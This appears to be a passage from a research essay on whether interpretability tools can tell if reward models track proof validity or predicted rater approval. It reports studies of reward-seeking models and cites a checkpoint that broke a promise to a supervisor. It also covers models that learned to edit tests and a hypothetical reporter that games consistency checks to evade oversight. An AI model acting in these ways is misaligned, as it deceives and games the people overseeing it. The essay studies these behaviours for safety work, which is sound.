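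But in the original Llama, the same feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning. The documents discuss machine learning, so the feature might have been active on them without special training. Answers with needless decimals also look technical, although answers with film recommendations don't. Running the original Llama on the same answers and documents would show how much of the activity came from the training. Removing the feature and checking whether the model still exploits the biases would show whether the feature matters to that behaviour.

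The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Someone who didn't might have seen the chemistry and labelled the feature "technical language". Sheshadri and colleagues did not test their model on auditors unaware of its training, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A researcher can change what the model believes about the rater and see whether its behaviour follows, rather than look for a representation of the rater. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on language models and their graders, the automated processes that score outputs during training, to find out whether a model does what its grader rewards even when its users or developers want something else.

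To change a belief, they fine-tuned the model on about 4,600 synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that present the belief as fact. The documents describe what the grader prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model has no example to imitate.

Changing a model's belief about what one authority likes did not show which authority's preferences the model followed. When documents taught a model that the grader likes a certain coding style, the model sometimes inferred that users would like it too, so even a model that followed only users' preferences would then adopt the style. In early tests, the size of the change was about the same whichever authority the documents described, even in models trained to please one in particular.

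The solution was to set two authorities against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents say that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use style f, the result is

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R))

A positive Δ means the model tends to follow the grader. Using log-odds keeps the effect visible even when a style is already very common or very rare.

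To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the language model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, and the version did favour users more than the original had. But it also means they didn't fully know the answer in advance, so the result isn't clear evidence for or against the method.

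The method was then applied to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tendency to follow the grader grew over the run, while comparisons between other authorities changed little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed for its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

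### Adapting the method to reward models

The same approach could test whether a reward model's score depends on what it has learned about raters. One copy would learn that raters like proofs with numbered steps while expert markers prefer continuous prose, and the other copy would learn the opposite. The researcher would then score a numbered version x and a prose version y of the same proof with both copies:

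Δ = [r₁(x) − r₁(y)] − [r₂(x) − r₂(y)]

Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are already log-odds, so they need no conversion. A positive Δ would mean that the score follows the raters.

Training a reward model on documents takes an extra step because it no longer has the output layer that predicts the next token. The researcher could temporarily restore that layer from the original language model, train on the documents and then put the reward head back. She would have to check that both copies still ranked the responses in ordinary comparisons the same way.

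Layout is a poor test of quality scoring because a reward model might treat the experts' preferred layout as part of what makes a proof good, so errors would work better. The documents for both copies would say that dividing by zero and failing to reverse an inequality each make a proof invalid. One copy would learn that raters usually catch the division error and miss the inequality error, and the other would learn the reverse. The proofs' validity is the same in both cases, so quality scoring predicts no change. Approval prediction and corrected quality both predict a larger penalty for whichever error raters are said to catch.

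A null result would be hard to interpret. The o3 checkpoints could recall the documents in their written reasoning before they acted, whereas a simple reward model produces its score in a single pass. Højmark and colleagues found that even models that recalled the new facts when asked did not always use them in other tasks. The method might therefore work better on reward models that write a critique before scoring.

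### Do planted traits resemble natural ones?

Højmark and colleagues concede that the three versions they trained to please an authority learned from relatively little data and may have picked up shallow patterns instead of deep preferences. A method that detects these versions could still miss a trait that developed over a long training run.

Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more natural comparison. Redwood had rewarded them for code that passed tests, and both learned to edit the tests, though nobody had taught them to care about graders in general. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

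The bias-exploiting Llama is less natural because it was trained on descriptions of the biases before it learned to exploit them. This may be why a single feature was active both on the descriptions and when the model exploited the biases. A reward model trained on comparisons is not given a description of its raters' tendency to overlook division errors. It has to learn this from their choices, and it may end up with many small adjustments that no single feature represents.

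Bob's mistakes may also be unusually easy to isolate, because a name switches them on and a short rule produces them. Mallen and colleagues tested one part of this by varying the wording of the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B. The share of the gap recovered, averaged over seven probing methods and two variants, fell from 63% to 41%. Nearly all of the drop came from the two methods that don't use labels. The average for the five that do fell only from 76% to 74%.

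The concern with weak-to-strong training is that the planted mistakes may be too hard to copy. Burns and colleagues note that their students had no particular experience of small models' errors, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and may be good at predicting what people will think. A reward model could therefore copy human raters more readily than these students copied their supervisors. The experiment with the verdict written into the prompt shows how severe this copying could be.

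Reward models have one advantage in this kind of test because researchers can plant a rater's mistakes in the comparisons and then train the model exactly as they would an ordinary reward model. The only remaining difference is that the planted mistakes are likely to be simpler and more regular than those of real people.

### A blind test with two reward models

In a blind test, one team could train two reward models from the same language model, one on true labels and the other on systematically mistaken ratings. A second team would then try to tell which was which from the models' internal states.

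A program could generate 40,000 comparisons between short algebra solutions as training data, so that the trainers know which solutions are correct. In the true labels, a correct solution beats an incorrect one, and the shorter wins if both are correct. The mistaken ratings follow the same rule, except that the rater never notices when a solution divides by an expression that may be zero.

| Solution | Correct? | Does the mistaken rater accept it? |
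|---|---|---|
| x² = 3x, so x(x − 3) = 0, so x = 0 or x = 3 | Yes | Yes |
| x² = 3x; divide by x, so x = 3 | No, it loses x = 0 | Yes |
| 3x = 12; divide by 3, so x = 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2x = 6, so x = 4 | No | No |

The true label for a comparison between the top two solutions favours the longer one. The mistaken rater thinks both are correct and picks the shorter one. The harmless division by 3 tests whether a model is just reacting to the word "divide".

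Before the analysts start, the trainers would have to confirm that the planting worked, because students don't always copy their supervisors' mistakes. Some of Mallen and colleagues' models hardly learned Bob's errors. The trainers would keep only pairs of reward models that differ clearly on new disagreement cases and are equally accurate on everything else.

The analysts would get labelled solutions that the mistaken rater judges correctly. For a much larger set that includes solutions the rater misjudges, they would get only item numbers, scores and internal states from the middle and later layers. The text would be hidden because the algebra is so easy that the analysts could mark it themselves and identify the models from their scores. The analysts could request patches by item number, and the trainers would run them.

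The analysts could train a validity probe on a middle layer, using the labelled solutions, and then search the unlabelled set for items that the probe classifies as invalid but the model scores highly. A cluster of these in only one of the models would suggest that that model had learned from the mistaken ratings. They could check this by patching the validity state from a correct solution into those items and seeing whether the score changed less than it does for ordinary errors.

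A second team would get the same scores and labels but no internal states. It could see where the two models disagree but would have little basis for deciding which was right. It might guess that the model that gave higher scores had learned from the mistaken rater. To make that guess unreliable, the rater in half of the pairs should wrongly reject some type of correct solution instead of accepting an incorrect one.

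A single pair would be weak evidence, since a team that guesses is right half the time. With 20 pairs, each with a different planted mistake, a guessing team would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The teams should also state a probability for each answer, and the trainers would average the squared errors. A team that always says 50% would score 0.25. Five extra pairs, in which both models had learned from true labels, would show whether a team becomes confident when there is no planted mistake to find.

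The trainers would know which labels each model had learned from and whether it had copied the mistakes, but not how it had copied them. A model trained on the mistaken ratings could have learned to predict approval, to adjust an estimate of quality, or to count cues. Identifying that model would therefore not show that the analysts had found its mechanism.

If the analysts did no better than guessing, their tools would have missed a large difference produced by a simple rule, and findings from the same tools on ordinary reward models should be given little weight. If they were confident but usually wrong, their validity probe had probably learned to predict the ratings. That would be worse, because the probe would make a model that tracks predicted rater belief look like one that tracks quality. If the team without internal states did equally well, access to those states would not have improved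 the results.

If the analysts succeeded, the trainers could repeat the test with human mistakes. They would replace the rule with the choices of people who had a minute to compare two solutions, and keep the true labels for the other model. If the analysts then failed, that would suggest that the tools can find a single, simple mistake but not the mixture of habits that shapes real raters' choices.

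## How far internal evidence can be trusted where outputs cannot be checked

The trainers in the blind test know which algebra solutions are correct, but nobody knows whether the 400-page proof is. A researcher who applies a validity direction to that proof is therefore extrapolating from easier proofs. Several objections to this extrapolation apply to every method, however well it did on proofs that people could check.

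### Labels that run out

Every search for a validity direction starts from labels, whether they are used to train a probe or to choose pairs for patching. If careful mathematicians supply the labels, a direction that tracks validity and one that tracks what a competent mathematician would accept will fit them almost equally well. The two differ only where the mathematicians are wrong, so replacing hurried raters with experts still leaves it unclear whether a direction tracks validity or the experts' judgment.

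Alignment Research Center considers a series of increasingly careful judges, H(1), H(2), ..., whose verdicts eventually become correct. A developer trains a network on the verdicts of the first N judges and hopes that it generalises to the truth. But the network could learn to imitate some later judge H(M), who is better than any in the data but still misses certain kinds of tampering. If imitating H(M) is simpler than reporting the truth, nothing in the training favours the truth. The developer could tag each verdict with its judge's number, so that the network learns how verdicts change along the series. She would then have to ask for the verdict of a judge far beyond any in the data, whose number the network was never trained to interpret.

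The best reply is to use labels that don't come from a judge. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules, so clean notation doesn't affect the result. For forecasts and software, later events can supply the labels, such as whether it rained on the day a forecast covered.

Such labels are most useful where experts got the answer wrong, because a direction that tracks expert opinion, unlike one that tracks validity, will misclassify those cases.

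But reward models read ordinary mathematical prose, so someone has to translate each proof into the formal language, and the translation may repair an error or add one. Neither formalised proofs nor forecasts with known outcomes are random samples. A direction that tracks validity in mathematics may also have no counterpart for a policy essay. The Alignment Research Center has a similar worry that a reporter trained in simulations, where the truth is on record, may translate honestly there but not in the real world.

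If someone could formalise the 400-page proof, she could run the checker and would not need the direction. Independent labels therefore widen the range of proofs on which a direction has passed a test, but the proofs of interest always lie outside that range. Mallen and colleagues' probes generalised from easy questions to hard ones, which is encouraging, but the answers to the hard questions were also known.

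### Many explanations of one network

Correct labels don't guarantee that a finding identifies the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network lead to only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

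The researchers searched in two ways for explanations of how a network computes XOR. First, they listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to output, and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly alone. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and each circuit allowed about 536 consistent readings on average. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as an algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another.

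As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for reward models, whose task is much broader than computing XOR.

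Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may be a poor guide to large ones, but they think anyone who claims the problem would go away in large networks should have to show why. Feature dictionaries for real language models have a related problem. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different results.

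A pragmatic answer is that if an explanation predicts what a network does and lets people control it, perhaps it doesn't matter that other explanations would work equally well. This seems right for XOR, because there are only four clean inputs and every perfect explanation agrees on all of them. But explanations of a reward model can agree on every tested proof and still disagree about the 400-page one.

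A developer needs to know whether the reward model's score depends on validity in every explanation that survives testing. The explanations can differ on which neurons carry validity, so she doesn't need a unique one. If the score depends on validity in some explanations and on expected approval in others, the evidence hasn't settled her question, even if each explanation fits perfectly.

### Maps powerful enough to fit anything

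Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. To test whether a reward model checks a proof's validity and then scores it, a researcher applies a reversible map that rewrites an internal state in new coordinates. She treats some of these coordinates as the validity variable, replaces their values with those from a run on another proof, reverses the map and lets the network continue. This is activation patching in coordinates she chooses. The map is usually linear, although causal abstraction doesn't require it.

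Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it if there is no limit on the map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. A fit found with such a map is therefore no evidence of which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that every layer's state distinguishes all the inputs, that for each possible output every layer has some state that would produce it, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Real language models come close to meeting these assumptions.

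Roughly, the argument works because the map can do all the computation. The state identifies the proof being read, so a powerful enough map can compute whether that proof is valid and write the answer into a coordinate. When the researcher changes the coordinate, the reversed map can produce a state that makes the network give the output the algorithm specifies, even if the network never computed validity.

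The experiments show that such maps are learnable in practice. One task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm identifies the order of the names and picks the recipient. With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm to untrained language models with random weights on 100% of the interventions. With linear maps, a model with 410 million parameters came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained.

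Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the trivial result, but researchers disagree about whether networks encode variables only linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks have done so. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several papers as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

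Searching only for linear features is justified in a reward model's final state, because the linear head can use only linear features. In earlier layers, the restriction is an assumption, and if it is wrong, the search will miss things that affect the score.

The theorem covers only algorithms whose outputs match the network's, so scores on disagreement cases can still rule out quality scoring, whatever map a researcher uses. Those scores can't distinguish corrected quality from approval prediction, and a flexible enough map could make either one fit.

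A related argument comes from mathematical logic, where a set of sentences can be true under many interpretations of its words. Suppose people train a reporter for the vault on a thousand answers of the form "the diamond is safe". All of them are true if the reporter takes "diamond" to mean "whatever looks like a diamond on camera". The reporter then translates the predictor's state accurately, but with a meaning people didn't intend. If they made mistakes in the training answers, this interpretation fits even better than the intended one. A researcher who looks for a direction that fits her labels and names it "validity" has the same problem, because the direction may represent something else that also fits them.

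More labels help rule out interpretations that fit by accident, since few properties always occur together. But if the same teacher supplies the new labels, they can't rule out the interpretation that the direction tracks what the teacher believes. Comparing the reward model with the language model it was trained from might help. If the direction was already there before training on the raters' comparisons, it can't have come from those raters, though it could still have come from the people who wrote the pretraining text.

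### An intervention that a bad reporter passes

The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ways to get an honest reporter, received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32. It answered the main families of proposals with counterexamples, bad reporters that would pass the proposed test. One counterexample concerns an intervention similar to activation patching.

The proposal was to check whether a reporter's answers stay consistent with one another when someone alters the predictor. A researcher makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips the answer to one question, say from "the diamond is on the pedestal" to "it isn't", then reruns the computation that follows and asks further questions. If the reporter reads what the predictor actually represents about the room, its other answers should also change in ways that make sense, and a person judges whether they do.

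The counterexample passes as follows:

1. The reporter watches one small part of the predictor's state, called the signal.
2. While the signal looks normal, the reporter answers as a human simulator would.
3. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond were gone".
4. It then answers as a person would who had watched the video and was imagining that the diamond was gone.
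5. Altering the signal takes a smaller change than editing the predictor's whole picture of the room, so the search for the smallest change selects it.

The answers are consistent and the person approves them, but the reporter never used what the predictor had computed about the diamond.

This counterexample seems far-fetched for reward models as developers now train them. A reporter would develop such a scheme only if its training rewarded passing the test, and developers don't train reward models to pass patching tests. The counterexample still shows that the test offers no guarantee, though not that it usually fails. It becomes more relevant if developers start to train against their own measurements.

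### When the outputs change

Developers normally freeze a reward model's weights while they train a language model on its scores, so a direction's weight in the score stays the same throughout that training. How well the direction tracks validity can still change, because training changes the proofs the language model writes.

Suppose, for illustration, that a validity probe catches 90% of ordinary errors and 40% of well-hidden ones. If a tenth of the errors are well hidden, the probe catches 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85% overall. If training raises the well-hidden share to 80%, it catches only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, even though neither the probe nor the reward model has changed. It is natural to expect such a shift, because reinforcement learning favours outputs that score well, and errors that the reward model detects tend to lower the score.

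Averages over ordinary outputs are a poor guide to what a reward model will reward during training. A patching study might find that validity accounts for most of the score gap between typical proofs, but training the language model against that reward model then favors outputs whose scores are raised a lot by other factors.

Researchers can repeat the study on fresh outputs at intervals, but this needs new labels, which people may no longer be able to supply. Planting errors in fresh proofs partly solves this problem, even when nobody can confirm that the original proofs are correct. However, planted errors may be easier to detect than those that survived training.

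### When a measurement becomes a target

A developer could measure how strongly a reward model's score depends on predicted rater belief, then train the model to reduce that number. The number would fall if the dependence weakened, but also if it continued in a form the measurement misses, and the training penalty would be the same in both cases.

After such training, a low number is therefore weaker evidence that the model tracks quality. Suppose that before the training, a model that tracks quality had a 0.9 chance of a low number and a model that tracks rater belief had a 0.3 chance. If the two kinds of model were equally likely to begin with, a low number raises the probability of quality tracking to 75%. If the training raises the two chances to 0.95 and 0.9, the same low number raises that probability only to 51%.

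Most of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples follow this pattern. One family of proposals rewards a reporter for giving varied answers about situations that look identical on camera, because an honest reporter would tell them apart. But a dishonest reporter can earn the reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video.

Developers can keep some measurements out of training and use them only to evaluate the finished model. This preserves most of their value. Some is still lost if a developer trains 50 reward models and keeps the one that scores best on these measurements, because this partly selects for models that the measurements misjudge.

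A comment on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that internal states may be more faithful than outputs because companies put heavy pressure on what their models write. Training a reward model likewise affects its internal states only through its scores. Internal evidence keeps this advantage only as long as developers leave measurements of the internal states out of training.

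### Finding a dependence and failing to find one

Finding that a score depends on rater belief is more informative than failing to find it, because one well-confirmed case, on any set of outputs, is enough to refute the claim that the score tracks quality alone. Supporting that claim would require a search that finds no dependence across every way the network might represent raters, including ways that nobody thought of.

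The miss rate m is the chance that the search finds nothing in a model that does track rater belief. The false alarm rate f is the chance that it reports a dependence in a model that tracks quality. Starting from even odds,

P(belief tracking, if found) = (1 − m) / (1 − m + f)

P(quality tracking, if not found) = (1 − f) / (1 − f + m)

The table uses a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Miss rate | Belief tracking, if the search finds a dependence | Quality tracking, if it finds none |
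|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 60% | 89% | 61% |
| 90% | 67% | 51% |

With a miss rate of 60%, a finding is strong evidence, while an empty search barely changes the odds. At 90%, a finding is weaker evidence too, because true detections are only twice as common as false alarms. A finding is therefore much stronger evidence than an empty search only if false alarms are rare, so researchers have to confirm by intervention that the reward model depends on a feature, rather than rely on the feature's label.

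Better tools won't remove one source of false alarms. Readability is arguably part of what makes a proof good, so a feature for "readers will follow this" could raise the score even in a model that tracks quality, and a researcher might mistake this for dependence on rater belief. A finding that the score rises because readers will miss an error is safer evidence of that dependence, since no sensible standard of quality rewards an error for going unnoticed. Even this finding wouldn't show how much of the score depends on belief, and a model that estimates quality and then adjusts for errors readers will miss would produce it too.

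Nobody has measured the miss rate for a search of this kind. Testing the method on reward models with a planted dependence would give an estimate. If it found the dependence in all 20 models tested, its true miss rate on such models could still be as high as 14%, because a method with that miss rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time. The rate is probably higher on natural models, since real raters' habits are messier than planted rules.

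Running several methods helps if they miss different things. Three independent searches, each with a 60% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, would all find nothing in 22% of belief-tracking models. If all three found nothing, the probability of quality tracking would rise to about 80%. But if all three look for linear directions using the same labels, they may miss the same models, and the probability could stay near 61%.

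Alignment Research Center describes a case in which a check of internal states would always miss a human simulator. Some contestants proposed recognising a human simulator by its resemblance to a network known to predict people, for example by training a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal states, or by looking for shared structure. A scrambled simulator would defeat these checks because it gives the same answers but its internal states are useless for any other purpose. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating honestly, even the scrambled version may be simpler than honest translation, and training could arrive at it. There is no evidence that ordinary reward model training produces anything like this. A more mundane worry is that the relevant states are spread out and untidy.

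Commenters on Nanda's post discussed how much of a network people would have to understand before a search that found nothing counted as evidence. One suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, where anything harmful would have to be. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addresses. A third doubted that the understood part would be free of anything harmful, because the exact strengths of labelled features can carry information that the labels don't describe.

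For reward models, the proposal is more feasible than it sounds. SARM, the reward model with a built-in sparse autoencoder, already computes its score only from a list of features. A developer could delete every feature that had failed a test on disagreement cases and score outputs with the rest, though the third commenter's doubt would still apply to the features she kept.

### Positions on relying on interpretability

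*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) makes the case for optimism. In it Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would have a high chance of revealing a wide range of faults. He would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As part of his evidence, he cites an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. He acknowledges that coverage is incomplete. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts.

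On this view, a developer would scan a reward model before using it, much as in the small-scale blind test. The low coverage directly affects the miss rate, because a dictionary that omits most of a network's concepts may well omit the concept of a hurried reader. Amodei also imagines developers following the doctors' routine of scan, treatment and second scan. That works if the treatment targets the disease, but a developer would learn much less from the second scan if she chose the treatment to improve the scan result.

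Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning ones with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current approach will reach this level for systems far more capable than people, whether it examines internal states or only behaviour. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to measure progress against. He still wants the research to continue, as one of several imperfect defences.

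His argument concerns AI systems that deceive, and part of it applies poorly to reward models, because there is no obvious reason to expect a model that outputs one number to hide how it computes it. Proving a negative is just as hard for reward models, though. The layered approach also suits them, since internal tests that are worse than output tests can still catch faulty models that the output tests miss. If output tests catch 70% of faulty reward models and internal tests independently catch 40%, together they catch 82%. If the internal tests catch only models that the output tests already caught, the total stays at 70%.

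Both companies' interpretability teams have since moved towards practical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced that they were turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress empirically. For reward models, that would mean preferring a method that does better in a blind test to one that gives a more complete explanation.

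*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, made partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If reward models that write critiques also begin to leave more of their reasoning unwritten, their critiques will reveal less about their scores, and the case for examining internal states will be stronger even if the tools are no better.

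Optimism about full understanding returned in October 2026 with an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, calls it important work but warns that the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable. *The Beauty of Something Grown* is more hopeful but concedes that Cammarata may be wrong about the result or what it means.

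Nanda responded that understanding single neurons doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination. If Cammarata is right, though, researchers could list more of what a reward model represents, and failing to find rater features would be stronger evidence that the model has none.

It would not settle what to call the things on the list. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an image model that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Its responses had looked like an arbitrary mixture until he proposed that it detects pointed shapes. The neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, which supports his label. Choosing between "valid" and "looks valid to an expert" would require similar contrasting examples, which nobody can supply for proofs that experts can't check.
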